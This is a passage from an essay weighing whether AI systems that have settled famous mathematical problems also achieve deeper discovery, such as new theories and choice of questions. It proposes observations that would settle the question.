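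De Toffoli and Duede are right that a certificate is not an explanation, but "empty triumph" is too strong. The certificate made hundreds of conditional results usable at once, and the written explanations followed quickly. Understanding without reliable checking is also risky. Fukui describes how the Italian school of algebraic geometry, celebrated for its insight, published claims between the 1880s and 1930s that were false or rested on unsound foundations.

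Gowers's worry is harder to answer. The Riemann hypothesis attracts readers because it is famous, so its proof is the most likely to be explained. Each of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October has far fewer potential readers. In a July lecture, Tao recommended giving less credit for proving a result first and more for finding its "right proof rather than its first proof". Sanderson similarly wants universities to reward original explanations that show why each idea is natural to try. *Illustration beyond Proof* (Stange and Harriss, 2026) makes a related case for mathematical pictures and models. Such rewards would help only if people still wanted to do this work rather than leave it all to AI systems.

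### Was the skeptic right about deep discovery?

Some skeptics accepted all along that AI would solve hard problems but expected it to be slow at deeper work. In May 2026 François Charton, an engineer at AxiomMath, told Physics World that theory building was "completely out of reach right now" and would probably remain so for some time. Several mathematicians told Understanding AI much the same that summer. The Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman was unconvinced, because people had earlier said that AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would never do research. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thought the evidence fitted both views.

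If deep discovery means finding new methods, the skeptic was wrong. AI systems have produced or helped produce several methods that surprised specialists, and other researchers have reused at least two of them.

If deep discovery means building theories or choosing important questions, the prediction of slow progress is still mostly untested. No theory by an AI system has yet been widely adopted, but there has been very little time for that. Suppose that even if AI could build good theories, there would be only a 20% chance that one would have been widely adopted by now. Then the lack of one multiplies the odds in the skeptic's favor by only 1/0.8, or 1.25. AI systems have mostly worked on questions that people gave them, so their work is weak evidence about which questions they would choose.

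Premise G is therefore doubtful for AI. The famous problems turned out to be a reasonable test of its ability to find proofs and methods, but they may be a poor test of how well it can do the rest of a mathematician's work.

A direct test of this question may be close. On 7 December Alpöge announced that he and Claude had settled the abc conjecture and a series of other major problems in number theory. Lausson (2026), in *« C'est énorme pour la théorie des nombres »*, reports that Alpöge posted 41 files, none containing a proof. Alpöge wrote that the key had been to find "the right definition", after which everything was ready, but he didn't release the definition either.

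The physicist and mathematician Peter Woit thought it would mark a new era if AI agents had found fundamental definitions that Scholze and his collaborators couldn't. In a comment under *The Singularity* (Woit, 2026), the number theorist Yiannis Sakellaridis guessed that the definition adapts an existing idea and that Scholze and others deserve credit. If so, he thought, AI would still be very far from doing research autonomously. Outsiders can't tell which is the case until Alpöge publishes the definition and explains how he and Claude found it.

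It would help to agree on tests beforehand, because mathematicians tend to redefine their work as machines improve. In 2014 Jordan Ellenberg predicted that if machines took over much of what people called research, mathematicians would reclassify it as "computation". Anyone who does this after every success can go on saying that AI never does anything deep. Several observations would be hard to explain away:

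- Mathematicians with no ties to an AI company adopt a definition that an AI system proposed, and use it on problems it wasn't designed for. This would show that the skeptic was wrong about theory building.
- Specialists choose which of a mixed set of new conjectures to work on, without knowing which came from AI. If they choose the AI conjectures as often as the human ones, and the work proves equally fruitful, the skeptic was wrong about questions too.
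- An AI system finds a concept that shortens the Riemann proof enough for a graduate course, and students who take the course can use the concept to solve new problems.
- By the early 2030s, AI has settled hundreds more famous problems, but people have introduced nearly all the new concepts that mathematicians use. This would strongly support the skeptic.
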